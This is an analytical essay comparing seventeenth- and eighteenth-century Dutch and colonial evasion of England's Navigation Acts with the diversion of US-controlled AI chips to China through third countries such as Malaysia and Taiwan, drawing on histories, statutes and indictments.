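# Dutch evasion of the Navigation Acts as a precedent for AI chip diversion through third countries

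## What the Navigation Acts and the AI chip controls forbid

The Navigation Acts were English laws that fixed which ships could carry which goods to and from England and its colonies, and by what route. Parliament passed the main ones in 1651, 1660, 1663, 1673 and 1696, and they shaped British trade until the middle of the nineteenth century. When the first was passed, Dutch merchants ran much of Europe's carrying trade, and Amsterdam was the leading entrepôt, a port where merchants gather and store goods from many places, then sell and ship them on to other markets. UK Parliament's *The Navigation Laws* describes the Dutch of that time as a "storehouse" for goods from all over the world, and the 1651 law as an attempt to weaken their position.

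Since October 2022, the US AI chip controls have required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, writes and enforces these controls.

Traders have evaded both the Navigation Acts and the AI chip controls by routing goods through third countries and territories. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries they used Amsterdam, Rotterdam and the Dutch Caribbean islands of Curaçao and St Eustatius. Since 2022 chips have reached China through Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and other places. The similarity might suggest that such controls fail, or that they can achieve their purpose despite widespread evasion. Chips may also be so unlike tobacco that the earlier case is no guide to the current one.

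The chip controls also differ from the best-known anti-Dutch provision, the origin rule of 1651, in that they restrict exports rather than imports. The origin rule barred English merchants from bringing in foreign goods from a Dutch warehouse. The part of the Acts that most resembles the chip controls is the enumeration rule of 1660, under which certain colonial products could go only to England or another English colony.

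### Ships, origins and lists: 1651 to 1671

Under the Navigation Act of October 1651, goods from Asia, Africa or America could enter England, Ireland or the colonies only in ships owned by English people or colonists, with mostly English crews. European goods could come in English ships or in ships of the country that produced them. A French ship could therefore bring French wine to London, but a Dutch ship could not.

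The origin rule bound English ships too. They could load foreign goods only where the goods were grown or made, or at the port from which they were usually first shipped. An English captain who wanted pepper had to fetch it from the usual loading ports beyond the Cape of Good Hope and could not buy it in Amsterdam, however cheap it was there. Breaking either rule meant losing the ship and cargo, and half the proceeds went to whoever seized the goods and sued.

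One of the first Act's exceptions let merchants ship Italian silk from Amsterdam, Rotterdam and nearby ports if it had come overland from Italy and its owners swore that they had bought it there, for themselves, with the proceeds of English goods. The Act thus relied on an oath to establish the origin of silk that passed through Dutch ports.

After the monarchy returned in 1660, Parliament re-enacted the policy. *An Act for the Encourageing and increasing of Shipping and Navigation*, as published by British History Online, keeps the origin rule nearly word for word, but the master and at least three-quarters of the crew now had to be English. The colonial shipping rule now covered exports as well as imports, and foreigners could no longer work in the colonies as merchants or agents. But Parliament narrowed the shipping rule for European goods to a list that included timber, salt, pitch, hemp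 and wine, as well as everything from Russia and the Ottoman Empire.

When Parliament passed the 1660 Act, it already expected people to pass off foreigners' goods and ships as English, a practice then called "colouring", and the Act contains provisions against both forms. Anyone claiming a foreign-built ship as English had to swear before a customs officer that no foreigner held any share in it, directly or indirectly, and to state under oath when, where, from whom and for how much he had bought it. The officer then issued a certificate and kept a register.

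For some goods, Parliament soon stopped using origin as the test. A customs law of 1662, which British History Online also prints, banned importing certain goods from the Netherlands and Germany in any ship and on any pretext. The banned goods included spices, tobacco, pitch, tar, salt, olive oil and all wines except Rhenish. An officer enforcing the ban needed to know only where the ship had loaded the goods, even if they had first come from somewhere else.

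The enumeration rule takes its name from the list of products in the 1660 Act: sugar, tobacco, cotton, indigo, ginger, and fustic and other dyewoods. These enumerated goods could leave an English colony only for England, Wales, Ireland or another English colony. A Virginia planter could send tobacco to London or Barbados but not to Amsterdam. Grain was not on the list, so an English ship could carry it elsewhere.

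Parliament enforced enumeration with a bond, a sum that a shipper forfeited if the cargo went to the wrong place. Before a ship left England for the colonies, someone had to pledge £1,000 if it was under 100 tons, or £2,000 if it was larger, with another person standing surety. If the ship then loaded enumerated goods in a colony, it had to land them at home. If a ship arrived from anywhere else, the colonial governor had to receive the bond before it could load, and he sent copies to London twice a year.

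In 1671, Parliament removed Ireland from the list of lawful destinations by striking the word "Ireland" out of the bonds. It complained in *An Act to prevent the planting of Tobacco in England* (British History Online) that the colonial trade would otherwise be "diverted from hence, and carryed elsewhere". Diversion is now the standard term in export control for moving a controlled item to a buyer or country other than the one declared or permitted.

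### The staple, the duty and the courts: 1663 to 1696

The staple rule of 1663 governed trade in the other direction, from Europe to the colonies. From March 1664, most European goods bound for an English colony had to be loaded in England, Wales or Berwick and shipped directly from there in an English-built ship with a largely English crew. Parliament set out its reasons in *An Act for the Encouragement of Trade* (British History Online). It wanted to keep the colonies in "firmer dependance", employ English ships and sailors, sell English woollens, and make the kingdom a staple, meaning a compulsory market, for both colonial and foreign goods. The act exempted salt for the New England and Newfoundland fisheries, wine from Madeira and the Azores, and servants, horses and provisions from Scotland and Ireland.

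The same Act also punished any English customs officer who let sugar, tobacco or the other listed goods go to a foreign country before they had come ashore in England. Merchants could then re-export them to other countries. In the eighteenth century, according to UK Parliament, merchants usually paid duty when such goods landed and got a refund, called the "drawback", when they re-exported them. A Dutch smoker could therefore lawfully have Virginia tobacco, as long as it had come through England.

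Colonies could trade enumerated goods among themselves free of customs, but by 1673 Parliament had found that some colonists were lawfully receiving another colony's tobacco or sugar and then carrying it to Europe or selling it to foreign ships. *An Act for the incouragement of the Greeneland and Eastland Trades*, published by British History Online, therefore imposed a duty, payable in the colony, on anyone who loaded enumerated goods without first giving a bond to land them in England. The duty was a penny a pound on tobacco, a halfpenny a pound on cotton, five shillings a hundredweight on white sugar and one shilling and sixpence on brown. Officers could take the duty in goods if the shipper had no cash. England's customs commissioners, not the colonial governors, managed its collection.

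Some colonists thought that once they had paid the duty in one colony, they could ship the tobacco to any market in Europe. Parliament rejected that interpretation in its 1696 enforcement law, *An Act for preventing Frauds and regulating Abuses in the Plantation Trade* (British History Online), which required shippers to give the bond as well as pay the duty.

Most of the 1696 Act concerned enforcement. Governors had to swear to enforce all the trade laws, and a governor who neglected them lost his post and forfeited £1,000. Customs officers in the colonies gained the same powers as those in England to search ships and enter houses and warehouses. An officer or informer could bring a case in a colonial court of admiralty, which handled maritime matters, and if the lawfulness of a shipment was disputed, the owner had to prove it. Anyone guaranteeing a bond had to be a known resident of the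 colony with enough property to pay it. The shipper had eighteen months to produce a certificate that the cargo had landed where the law required, and the penalty for forging one was £500. Every ship in the colonial trade had to be registered under an oath that no foreigner owned any part of it.

With the Navigation Acts, Parliament consistently sought ships and seamen, which it linked in 1660 to the kingdom's "Wealth Safety and Strength", as well as customs revenue and the middleman's profits. Richard Keyser, introducing the Acts in the University of Wisconsin's *Primary Sources*, describes their main goal as the greatest benefit for the mother country, during a contest with the Dutch that led to three wars between 1652 and 1674. Parliament could achieve all of these aims even if some merchants broke the law.

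### What the chip rules restrict

An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel, as training and running a large AI model requires. The best known are designed by Nvidia, an American company. A server is a computer that houses these chips, often eight at a time, along with memory and networking equipment, and a data centre is a building full of servers. Other things being equal, a developer with more computing capacity can train more capable models, run more experiments and serve more users. Analysts often measure this capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI converts other chips into this unit by comparing how many 8-bit operations they perform each second.

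The American case for the controls is mainly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, build autonomous military systems, and improve the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited surveillance of Chinese citizens.

That October 2022 rule added two entries to the American list of controlled goods: 3A090, for chips above a set performance level, and 4A090, for computers and assemblies containing them. A seller needed a licence to export these goods to China, re-export them there from another country, or transfer them within China. BIS would review most applications under a presumption of denial.

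American firms design most of these chips but have them made abroad, largely in Taiwan, so a rule covering only goods that leave the United States would have missed much of the trade. BIS therefore relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The 2022 rule created two new versions of it, for advanced computing and for supercomputers, and widened an existing one for firms on the Entity List, the US register of restricted companies and organisations. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2022) advised that the restrictions on those firms could apply to goods from a foreign plant whose equipment was based on certain US technology.

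In January 2023, BIS extended the controls to Macau, a Chinese territory with its own customs regime, partly because items sent there might go on to the mainland.

A second rule, issued in October 2023, changed how BIS measured chips. The 2022 test had combined raw performance with the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The new rule dropped the data-exchange test and based its thresholds on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip is controlled if it meets the criteria in any row below. Export Compliance Daily reported the thresholds for the lower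 tier, 3A090.b.

| Entry | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The rule also covers density because, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explained, a buyer could otherwise get the power of one restricted chip from a larger number of smaller ones. If a chip with a TPP of 8,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres were divided into four, each quarter would have a TPP of only 2,000, well below 4,800. Its density would still be 10, however, so it would be restricted under the second row of the table. The same rule left out certain chips not meant for data centres, including some high-end gaming chips.

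The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to more countries, with a presumption of approval for most of them. That presumption did not apply to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also added five "red flags", signs that a seller should examine a sale more closely.

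### How close the match is

Enumeration resembles the chip rules in method as well as direction. Both start from a list of goods, and both put obligations on the seller or shipper because the state cannot follow every cargo. Both also try to identify the real owner behind a nominal one. The registration oath of 1696 ruled out any foreign share held "directly or indirectly", and the 2023 test depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

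Enumeration, however, restricted the route goods took, not who could finally buy them. A merchant who ran tobacco straight to Amsterdam saved the English duties, the cost of the detour and the English middleman's margin, so evasion was worth no more than those savings. A Chinese company that obtains a forbidden chip gets something it may have no lawful way to buy. How much it will pay depends on what the computing is worth to it, which could be far more than the cost of a detour.

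The two cases also differ in who the middlemen are. In the seventeenth century, the Dutch were both rival and middleman. Parliament was trying to take business from them, and they ran the warehouses through which traders escaped its rules. In the chip trade, the rival is China, and the middlemen are in third countries that neither impose the controls nor are the buyer being restricted. Washington can bargain with the government of Malaysia or Singapore over chips in a way that Parliament could hardly bargain with Amsterdam over tobacco.

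### The argument from precedent

Someone who thinks the Navigation Acts show that chip controls must fail needs an argument along these lines:

1. A control on where goods may go opens a price gap between the markets it closes and those it leaves open.
2. Some third country can lawfully receive the goods.
3. Papers can hide the goods' real source or destination.
4. So the goods get through to the closed market.
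5. So the control fails.

Premise 1 is the easiest to support. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell in China for perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. For the Acts, the evidence is the difference between what Dutch traders offered colonial planters and what the planters could get through England. These price gaps can shrink. The duty of 1673 cut into the profit on shipments that avoided England, and any lawful way for Chinese companies to buy chips or rent computing abroad reduces what a smuggler can charge.

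Premise 2 held for tobacco as long as one colony could freely supply another. It held for chips in much of Southeast Asia until November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Lawful receipt depends on what the controlling state permits and what the receiving government tolerates, so the conduct of Dutch colonial officials and of Asian governments today bears on this premise.

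Evidence for premise 3 comes from the controlling states themselves. Parliament would not have set a £500 penalty for forged certificates if nobody had been forging them, and American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending Nvidia chips to a pass-through company that redirected them to China. But the two cases may differ in how easily the goods can be traced. Tobacco from many farms looks much alike, whereas advanced chips come from a handful of factories. A seller might also verify a chip's location by timing its replies to servers at known places, which would make false papers much less useful if the method works.

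If all three premises are true, it follows only that some goods get through, but step 4 depends on how much. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing capacity at the end of 2025, though the range is wide. The corresponding figure for the Acts would be the share of enumerated goods that reached Europe without passing through England. Historians have to reconstruct that share because the people involved deliberately avoided recording the trade.

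Step 5 is the weakest. It follows from step 4 only if a control must stop nearly all the trade it forbids to succeed, and neither government set that standard. Parliament wanted more English ships, more customs revenue and a larger English share of the entrepôt trade, and it could have had all of these while a good deal of tobacco went to Amsterdam. BIS wants to limit the advanced computing available to China's armed forces and AI developers. Its success depends less on how many chips evaded the controls than on how many China would have bought without them.

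## How Dutch and colonial merchants got round the Acts

The argument from precedent begins with a price gap that gave English colonists a reason to trade with the Dutch. In 1682 the governor of Jamaica reported that Dutch traders in the West Indies sold European goods for 20 to 30 per cent less than English merchants did and paid more for colonial produce. The historian Christian Koot cites the report in a chapter of *Dutch Atlantic Connections, 1680–1800*, edited by Oostindie and Roitman (2014).

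Traders exploited such gaps to bring goods from Dutch warehouses into England, take tobacco and sugar from the colonies to Dutch ports, and carry European and Asian goods from Amsterdam to the colonies.

### Why Amsterdam could undersell London

Amsterdam was a staple market (*stapelmarkt*), where merchants kept large stocks of goods from many countries. The stocks helped them cope with seventeenth-century shipping, which was slow and irregular, and with prices that could swing sharply when a fleet came late. A captain could put together a mixed cargo of linen, paper, wine and ironware there without sailing from port to port, and he would probably find a buyer for whatever he had brought. According to a review published by History in Focus, the historian David Ormrod found that the Netherlands, and Amsterdam in particular, had Europe's best distribution system for most of the century.

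Merchants brought their goods to the city because it suited them, since the city had no legal right to make them do so. Parliament's staple of 1663, however, was compulsory. It sent merchants through England when many would have preferred another route, so customs officers had to enforce it against the merchants' interests.

Dutch freight was also cheap. Shipbuilders cut timber in wind-driven sawmills, which lowered the cost of a hull, and developed a cargo ship, the fluyt, that needed a smaller crew. These savings mattered most for bulky goods such as grain, timber and tobacco, because freight made up much of their final price.

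Low Dutch duties widened the gap. Kenneth Morgan (2014) points out in *Anglo-Dutch Economic Relations in the Atlantic World, 1688–1783* that Britain taxed foreign tobacco and sugar heavily to give its own colonists an advantage in the British market, whereas the Dutch gave no such protection to goods from the Americas. On the Dutch island of St Eustatius, the duty on Dutch and East Indian goods was only 2 per cent of their value.

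English competitors found Dutch credit harder to match. An Amsterdam merchant could borrow money for a voyage against the ship, and often part of the cargo, under a contract that also served as insurance. As Kieft describes in *Windmills in the West Indies*, the merchant repaid the loan with a premium for the risk if the ship came home, but the lender lost his money if it sank or pirates took it.

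Dutch merchants passed some of this credit on to their customers. According to Morgan, in the eighteenth century they usually gave New York buyers twelve months to pay, so a shopkeeper could sell the cloth before paying for it. If he would otherwise have borrowed at 6 per cent, the delay was worth about as much as a 6 per cent discount.

The advantage could be far larger when English ships were scarce. In the 1640s, an official on St Kitts wrote that Dutch merchants sold shoes for 12 pounds of tobacco, and that the colony paid 40 or 50 without them. The English Civil War was disrupting trade at the time, so the figure of 20 to 30 per cent from the governor of Jamaica is probably a better guide to the usual difference.

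### Dutch-held goods in England

A merchant had to lie about the goods, the ship or the port to get a cargo past the origin rule. He could swear a false oath to claim the 1651 Act's exception for Italian silk, put a Dutch-owned ship in an Englishman's name, or send the goods through a port from which they could lawfully come.

Parliament thought merchants were doing such things. The *Customs Act 1662* opens with a complaint that people were using unlawful schemes, "daily put in Practice", to import prohibited goods and cheat the king of his duties, some in secret and others by open force against customs officers. The same Act banned listed goods from the Netherlands and Germany outright.

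The complaint is weak evidence of how much got through, because legislators who want new powers have a reason to describe an abuse as common. The preamble also groups the import of prohibited goods with the evasion of duties, which a merchant could commit with goods of lawful origin.

The best figures for Dutch-held goods entering Britain concern tea, and they come from a century later. *Tea*, a history of the drink in the years around the American Revolution, estimates that smugglers brought 4 to 6 million pounds of tea a year into Britain between 1765 and 1774. The English East India Company, which had a monopoly on importing tea, sold about 6.8 million pounds a year for use in Britain over the same period. On these estimates, smugglers supplied around two-fifths of the market, though the Company thought they supplied more than half.

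Tea from an Amsterdam warehouse broke the origin rule because it had not come straight from Asia, but smugglers carried it mainly to avoid the tax. In 1767, bohea, a common black tea, sold at auction in London for 2 shillings and 1 penny a pound before tax and cost 4 shillings and 5 pence after it. In Amsterdam it cost 1 shilling and 10 pence. Tax made up 28 pence of the 31-pence difference between the taxed London price and the Amsterdam price. If Parliament had repealed the origin rule and kept the tax, smuggling would have been just as profitable.

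Tea-smuggling routes show how easily goods could change their apparent source. Dutch and British traders bought tea from several European companies and moved it around the North Sea and the Channel. The Channel Islands, Dunkirk and the small Breton port of Roscoff served as depots. Merchants also bought legally imported tea in London, exported it to Ireland to claim back the tax, and then smuggled it back into Britain. Exports to Ireland rose from about 301,000 pounds a year in 1763–1767 to 924,000 in the next five years, and *Tea* attributes much of the increase to this fraud.

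The evidence here does not support a comparable estimate for the spices, wine and timber that Parliament had in mind in the 1650s and 1660s. Merchants had the means to get round the origin rule, and Parliament kept tightening the law, but neither fact shows what share of these goods merchants brought in illegally.

### Tobacco and sugar to Dutch ports

When Parliament listed tobacco and sugar in 1660, it restricted an established trade. In the 1630s, Dutch captains had sailed from colony to colony, selling provisions and manufactured goods for whatever tobacco they could find. This was risky. One captain, David de Vries, reached Virginia in 1635 when no tobacco was available. He left his cargo to be sold when the crop was ripe, but returned in September to find that nobody had followed his instructions.

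Dutch firms traded through agents stationed in the colonies. The Stam brothers, who settled on Virginia's Eastern Shore, shipped 100,000 pounds of tobacco in 1641, more than any single London merchant. De Vries counted four Dutch ships among the 34 in Virginia's tobacco trade in 1643, and in 1648 there were 12 out of 31. At Barbados, Dutch vessels made up between a tenth and a fifth of arrivals from 1640 to 1660. Koot offers these counts as snapshots and considers the full extent of the trade "almost impossible to quantify".

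After 1660 the English authorities expelled some of the Dutch residents, and enforcement made it harder for the remaining agents to stay. Trade in the Caribbean moved to the shore. Dutch merchants on St Eustatius sent sloops (small, fast sailing vessels) to the nearby English islands when the sugar and tobacco harvests came in, and merchants on Curaçao served planters in Barbados and Jamaica in the same way. In the Chesapeake, with its long, broken coastline, Dutch traders operated from New Netherland, which England seized in 1664 and renamed New York.

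This arrangement let the trade continue, but it worked less well than the one it replaced. An agent with a warehouse could buy sugar over several months, have a full cargo waiting when the ship arrived, and lend to planters he knew. A captain who came ashore at night could do little of this. The Acts therefore made Dutch trade more expensive and less reliable even where they failed to stop it.

Colonists also used one another's ports. Massachusetts merchants brought tobacco from the southern colonies to Boston and shipped it straight to Holland, according to Mises Daily, which is published by an institute that campaigns for free markets. Parliament described much the same practice when it imposed the duty of 1673.

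New York's merchants could lawfully send ships between New York and Amsterdam if they stopped at an English port to pay duty, and the government had granted the city's Dutch residents the rights of English subjects for this purpose. Frederick Philipse, one of the richest of them, regularly sent ships by way of Dover, Portsmouth or Falmouth in the 1670s. He and others got to know Englishmen in those ports who would receive the ships and pay the duty. Many of these voyages were legal, but on others the merchants declared only part of the cargo and hid the rest.

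In 1680 the *Experiment*, a 300-ton ship bound from Barbados to Amsterdam, put in at Falmouth to pay duty, as the law required, but the master did not unload the whole cargo. Samuel Hayne, a customs official, searched the hold and found more than a hundred large casks of sugar, along with tobacco, ginger and the dyewood fustic. The goods belonged to over thirty people in Barbados. Hayne concluded that Jewish merchants in Amsterdam had organised the voyage through relatives in Barbados and England. He made this claim in a pamphlet about the laws on foreigners, so it calls for more caution than his report of the hidden sugar and its colonial owners.

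Some New Yorkers posed as the organisers of voyages that Dutch partners had planned and paid for. To hide this, the partners hired English captains and crews and falsified the ships' registrations. Parliament had tried to prevent such "colouring" with the ownership oath of 1660, but the oath was of little use when the Englishman who swore it was part of the scheme.

In the eighteenth century, captains returning from New York or New England could sometimes avoid the rules by calling at Orkney, off the north coast of Scotland. They cleared part of their cargo there and carried the rest down the east coast and across to Amsterdam or Rotterdam. Because they had landed some goods in Britain, the voyage looked legal.

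In the Chesapeake, the Dutch tobacco trade had largely ended by then, for reasons that Koot argues had little to do with customs searches. During the wars with France between 1689 and 1713, the tobacco fleet sailed in naval convoys, which an alliance of London merchants and leading Virginia planters used to take much of the trade for themselves. The warships also discouraged Dutch captains from approaching, and the colonists who had once dealt with the Dutch were dying out.

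Sugar smuggling continued. In 1701 the governor of the Leeward Islands, Christopher Codrington, told London that colonists were secretly sending "many millions of sugars" a year to St Eustatius, Curaçao and the Danish island of St Thomas. According to another report, from 1710 or 1711, about fifty ships a year left Curaçao for Holland with produce from English plantations. Neither figure was a count by a disinterested observer, but both reports name Curaçao.

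### Goods from Amsterdam in the colonies

The staple rule required European goods bound for the colonies to pass through England first. New Yorkers who wanted to avoid this detour could land cargoes in coves and inlets in New Jersey, Connecticut and along Long Island Sound, many of which were far from any customs house.

One common route ran through the Caribbean. Merchants sent goods from a Dutch port to a small island, where they moved them to a ship owned in England or the colonies. That ship sailed north to a place such as Sandy Hook, at the entrance to New York's harbour. The crew unloaded there, carters took the goods overland to the city, and the ship entered port empty. A customs officer who searched it would find nothing, and the ship met the ownership rules. At other times merchants skipped the Caribbean and bought false papers or arranged a secret landing with a foreign supplier.

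These cargoes included coarse woollens, fine cloth, guns, gunpowder and tea, all at lower wholesale prices than English firms charged. New York buyers paid with wine from Madeira, the Azores or the Canaries, or with bills of exchange on Amsterdam, written orders for someone there to pay a stated sum. Morgan names four Amsterdam partnerships with close links to Dutch-speaking merchants in New York. So the trade relied on correspondence and reputation, like other long-distance trade, and buyers could get a year's credit for contraband.

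There were few customs officers. In New York City the customs house had one vessel, often out of service, and three men on foot. Smugglers routinely bribed officers. When officers seized a cargo, they auctioned it, and the smugglers could buy it back. Some smugglers used force. In 1771 a group bringing tea into Philadelphia overpowered the customs men and locked them below deck in their own boat.

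Tea is again the best-documented case. Legal imports into the North American colonies averaged 373,000 pounds a year from 1768 to 1772. *Tea* estimates that smugglers supplied between half and three-quarters of what colonists drank, which puts total consumption between 746,000 and 1.49 million pounds a year. Contemporaries guessed as high as 6.5 million, but some had a motive to exaggerate, because a larger market would justify larger trading concessions for their relatives.

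Much "Dutch" tea had never belonged to a Dutch company. Colonists used the name for any tea that came through the smuggling network around the North Sea, including tea that the Swedish and Danish companies had brought from China. The Swedish company sold more than nine-tenths of its tea abroad, and published its auction catalogues early enough for foreign buyers to attend. Samuel and William Vernon, merchants in Newport, Rhode Island, sent their ship *Dolphin* to Hamburg and told the captain to continue to Sweden, load tea there, and take it to the Danish island of St Croix. No part of that route touched Dutch territory. If Britain had closed Amsterdam, merchants like the Vernons could still have bought tea elsewhere.

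Parliament tried to make smuggling unprofitable. From 1767 it refunded the British duty on tea sent to the colonies and charged only 3 pence a pound there. At that year's London auction price, a pound of bohea cost a colonial importer 2 shillings and 4 pence with the new duty, compared with 1 shilling and 10 pence in Amsterdam. Neither price includes freight or merchants' profits. The duty now accounted for only half of the 6-pence difference. The rest came from the East India Company's auction prices, which the company cut too little to win buyers back. By 1773 it had 17 million pounds of unsold tea.

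The Tea Act of 1773 was meant to lower the legal price further. That October, someone in New York distributed a satire in the voice of Dutch tea agents on St Eustatius, who lamented that New Yorkers could now buy "good English Tea, for half the price we expected to extort". Boston 1775's *Follow the Tea Money, part 1* (2006) quotes the satire and reports the historian Benjamin Labaree's view that Dutch tea was cheap enough for its sellers to cut their prices again and still undersell the British, though at a smaller profit.

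### Curaçao and St Eustatius

Two small Dutch islands that produced little themselves connected many of these routes. St Eustatius (Statia) covers less than seven square miles, but it lies among the English Leeward Islands, about eight miles from St Kitts and within easy reach of French Guadeloupe. Curaçao is less than forty miles from Venezuela and has a fine natural harbour. Its merchants spoke several languages, dealt in bills of exchange and could get damaged ships repaired.

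The islands' trade also depended on Spanish and French restrictions. Curaçao began as a base for smuggling into Spanish America, and France banned foreign ships from its colonial ports in 1671. Each empire that closed its colonies to outsiders gave merchants another reason to trade at neutral ports. Wim Klooster argues in *Illicit riches* (1998) that illegal trade with Spanish, English and French colonies mattered far more than historians had realised, and that it helped the Dutch survive the loss of most of their territory in the Americas.

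A merchant who sailed to either island on speculation had a good chance of finding what he wanted, because so many others were doing the same. The islands resembled Amsterdam in this way, on a smaller scale. Prices were also low. In 1770, rum cost 40 per cent less there than in Barbados or Jamaica. Dutch neutrality made the islands even more useful when Britain and France were at war, as they often were.

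Shipping counts show that British colonists used St Eustatius constantly. In 1744, 525 vessels entered the island from the British West Indies and 476 left for them. In 1776, 354 arrived and 475 departed. The Low Countries, a magazine, puts total arrivals in the 1770s at around three thousand a year, as many as at Amsterdam. But many of the vessels from the British islands were small craft on short trips, especially to and from St Kitts, and much of what they carried was legal, so the counts don't measure how much tobacco or sugar escaped the Acts.

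For a few goods, customs records can be compared with what actually left St Eustatius. Bermuda's customs ledgers for 1770 show legal sugar imports of 78 hundredweight, yet Bermudians took three times that amount from St Eustatius alone. Their ships also left with at least 11,000 gallons of rum, twice the quantity landed legally. Bermudians carried goods for many other colonies, so some of this sugar and rum may never have been meant for Bermuda. Even so, the official ledgers omitted most of the trade.

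By 1756, New York captains commonly combined a lawful declaration with an unlawful detour. Morgan's description allows us to follow such a voyage:

1. The captain loads grain in New York and clears customs for Nevis or St Kitts. Both are British colonies, so the declared voyage complies with the Navigation Acts.
2. He sails south towards the declared port, and until the last few miles nothing about his course need look suspicious.
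3. He goes to St Eustatius instead, often with forged certificates to ease his passage. A paper stating that he had landed the grain on Nevis, for example, would have accounted for the cargo if an officer asked.
4. On the island he hands over the grain to French buyers. Britain was at war with France and had placed an embargo on this trade.
5. He takes on sugar and cocoa intended for Amsterdam, without paying the British duties.

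The captain was breaking several rules, not all of them in the Navigation Acts. In peacetime, colonists could lawfully sell provisions to foreign colonies, so the offence in step 4 was trading with the enemy. The sugar in step 5 broke the enumeration rule only if it came from an English plantation, and much of the sugar at St Eustatius was French. Once sugar was in a warehouse there, its origin would have been hard to tell.

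Such a stop also suited merchants who smuggled only a little. A ship sailing from Nevis to Rhode Island could call at St Eustatius for a few chests of tea and put them among its ordinary goods. In 1771, a contemporary described the island as the colonies' main source of tea.

Bonds gave officers limited protection. In 1749, William Popple, the governor of Bermuda, explained that a Dutch captain could visit each English settlement once, give a bond there, and never come back. The captain forfeited the money in theory, but someone still had to collect it. Dutch merchants could also easily pass as English, because Bermudian owners were willing to let them ship goods in sloops with genuine British registration.

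### The colonists' share

The term "Dutch evasion" leaves out the English colonists, who owned much of the cargo and many of the ships and usually took part willingly. In the 1630s the governor of Barbados, Henry Hawley, responded to royal orders against the Dutch trade by taxing it, charging foreign ships 20 shillings to anchor and 7 per cent on what they sold. When Parliament moved to exclude the Dutch in 1650 and 1651, the island's council and assembly replied that the old planters owed their survival to Dutch merchants.

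Officials whom Parliament expected to enforce the law also took part in the smuggling. Koot counts assemblymen, councillors and Christopher Codrington, governor of the Leeward Islands, among the smugglers of the late seventeenth century. This Codrington was the father of the governor who complained about the sugar in 1701.

By 1750 most of the inhabitants of St Eustatius were English, and some had set up stills there to make rum from French molasses. Irish merchants also lived on the island, some as naturalised Dutch citizens. Bermudians built sloops partly for the Dutch market, and by the 1720s were selling fifteen to twenty a year at St Eustatius, about half of what they built. In the 1740s Thomas Hancock ran ships in a triangle between his home port of Boston, the Caribbean and Holland. British financiers were also involved. When a Newport merchant house sent Nathaniel Hammond to Gothenburg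 for tea in 1770, he carried a bill drawn on a London firm.

In *Empire at the Periphery*, Koot (2011) treats these ties between British settlers and Dutch traders as a core part of Atlantic commerce that operated alongside British trade. The colonists repeatedly petitioned to make Dutch trade legal, though that would have removed the risks that made smuggling so profitable. Koot infers that they wanted more than a quick profit, and that many sincerely believed open trade would benefit both the colonies and the empire.

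The petitions are evidence of what colonists wanted, but they also fit a simpler explanation. Most planters were customers of smugglers. Legal Dutch trade would have given them cheap cloth and good sugar prices without the risk of losing a cargo, and only those who made their living from smuggling stood to lose from legalization.

Later events support the simpler reading, at least for sugar. By the 1720s, growing competition had pushed the world price below the price in Britain, where duties kept foreign sugar out, so the Acts now protected planters' incomes. Many of the richest estates had passed to absentee heirs or London firms with no experience of the Dutch trade, and these owners began to lobby for tighter rules. They were especially angry with New Yorkers and New Englanders, who supplied French plantations and brought back French sugar and molasses.

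Parliament responded with the Molasses Act of 1733, which put heavy duties on foreign sugar, rum and molasses entering the North American colonies. The Act did little to stop the trade, and St Eustatius became a black market for the French goods subject to the duties. By then the middlemen were often British subjects. One former sea captain observed that North American merchants had become to the French colonies what "the Dutch" had once been to the English.

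## How AI chips reach China through third countries

A New York captain who cleared customs for Nevis but sailed to St Eustatius lied about his destination. American prosecutors describe much the same lie in chip-smuggling cases, in which someone orders servers for a company in Southeast Asia and then sends them on to China.

Most public knowledge of these schemes comes from indictments. A grand jury hears only the prosecution before issuing an indictment, and decides only whether there is enough evidence for a trial. A guilty plea is stronger evidence, though only against the person who enters it. The cases are also a biased sample, because they include only people who got caught.

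### From Taiwan to China

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company produces most of Nvidia's advanced processors in Taiwan. Other contractors mount the processors on circuit boards. A server maker then builds the boards into servers and sells them to a data-centre operator, sometimes through a distributor.

The fullest public account of chip diversion through a third country concerns Supermicro (formally Super Micro Computer), a server maker in San Jose, California. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, describes the alleged route. Workers often assembled the servers in the United States. Supermicro shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, then delivered them to a buyer elsewhere in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1. A shipping company there repacked them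 in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Chips made in Taiwan, about a hundred miles from the Chinese coast, could therefore cross the Pacific twice before reaching China.

Such a detour would have used up much of the profit on a cargo of tobacco, but an extra flight adds very little to the price of a server. Epoch AI estimates that Company-1 bought about 80,000 chips for $2.5 billion, so a server with eight of them cost roughly $250,000.

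Every transaction in the chain could be lawful until the purchase order, when the buyer makes a false statement about who will use the servers. Prosecutors allege that two Supermicro managers directed executives at Company-1 to order the servers, and that Company-1 then presented itself as the end user, the organisation that would run them. The sale would have been legal if this had been true. When BIS required no licence for the destination country, no American official had to approve the order, so it was largely up to the manufacturer to check the buyer's claim.

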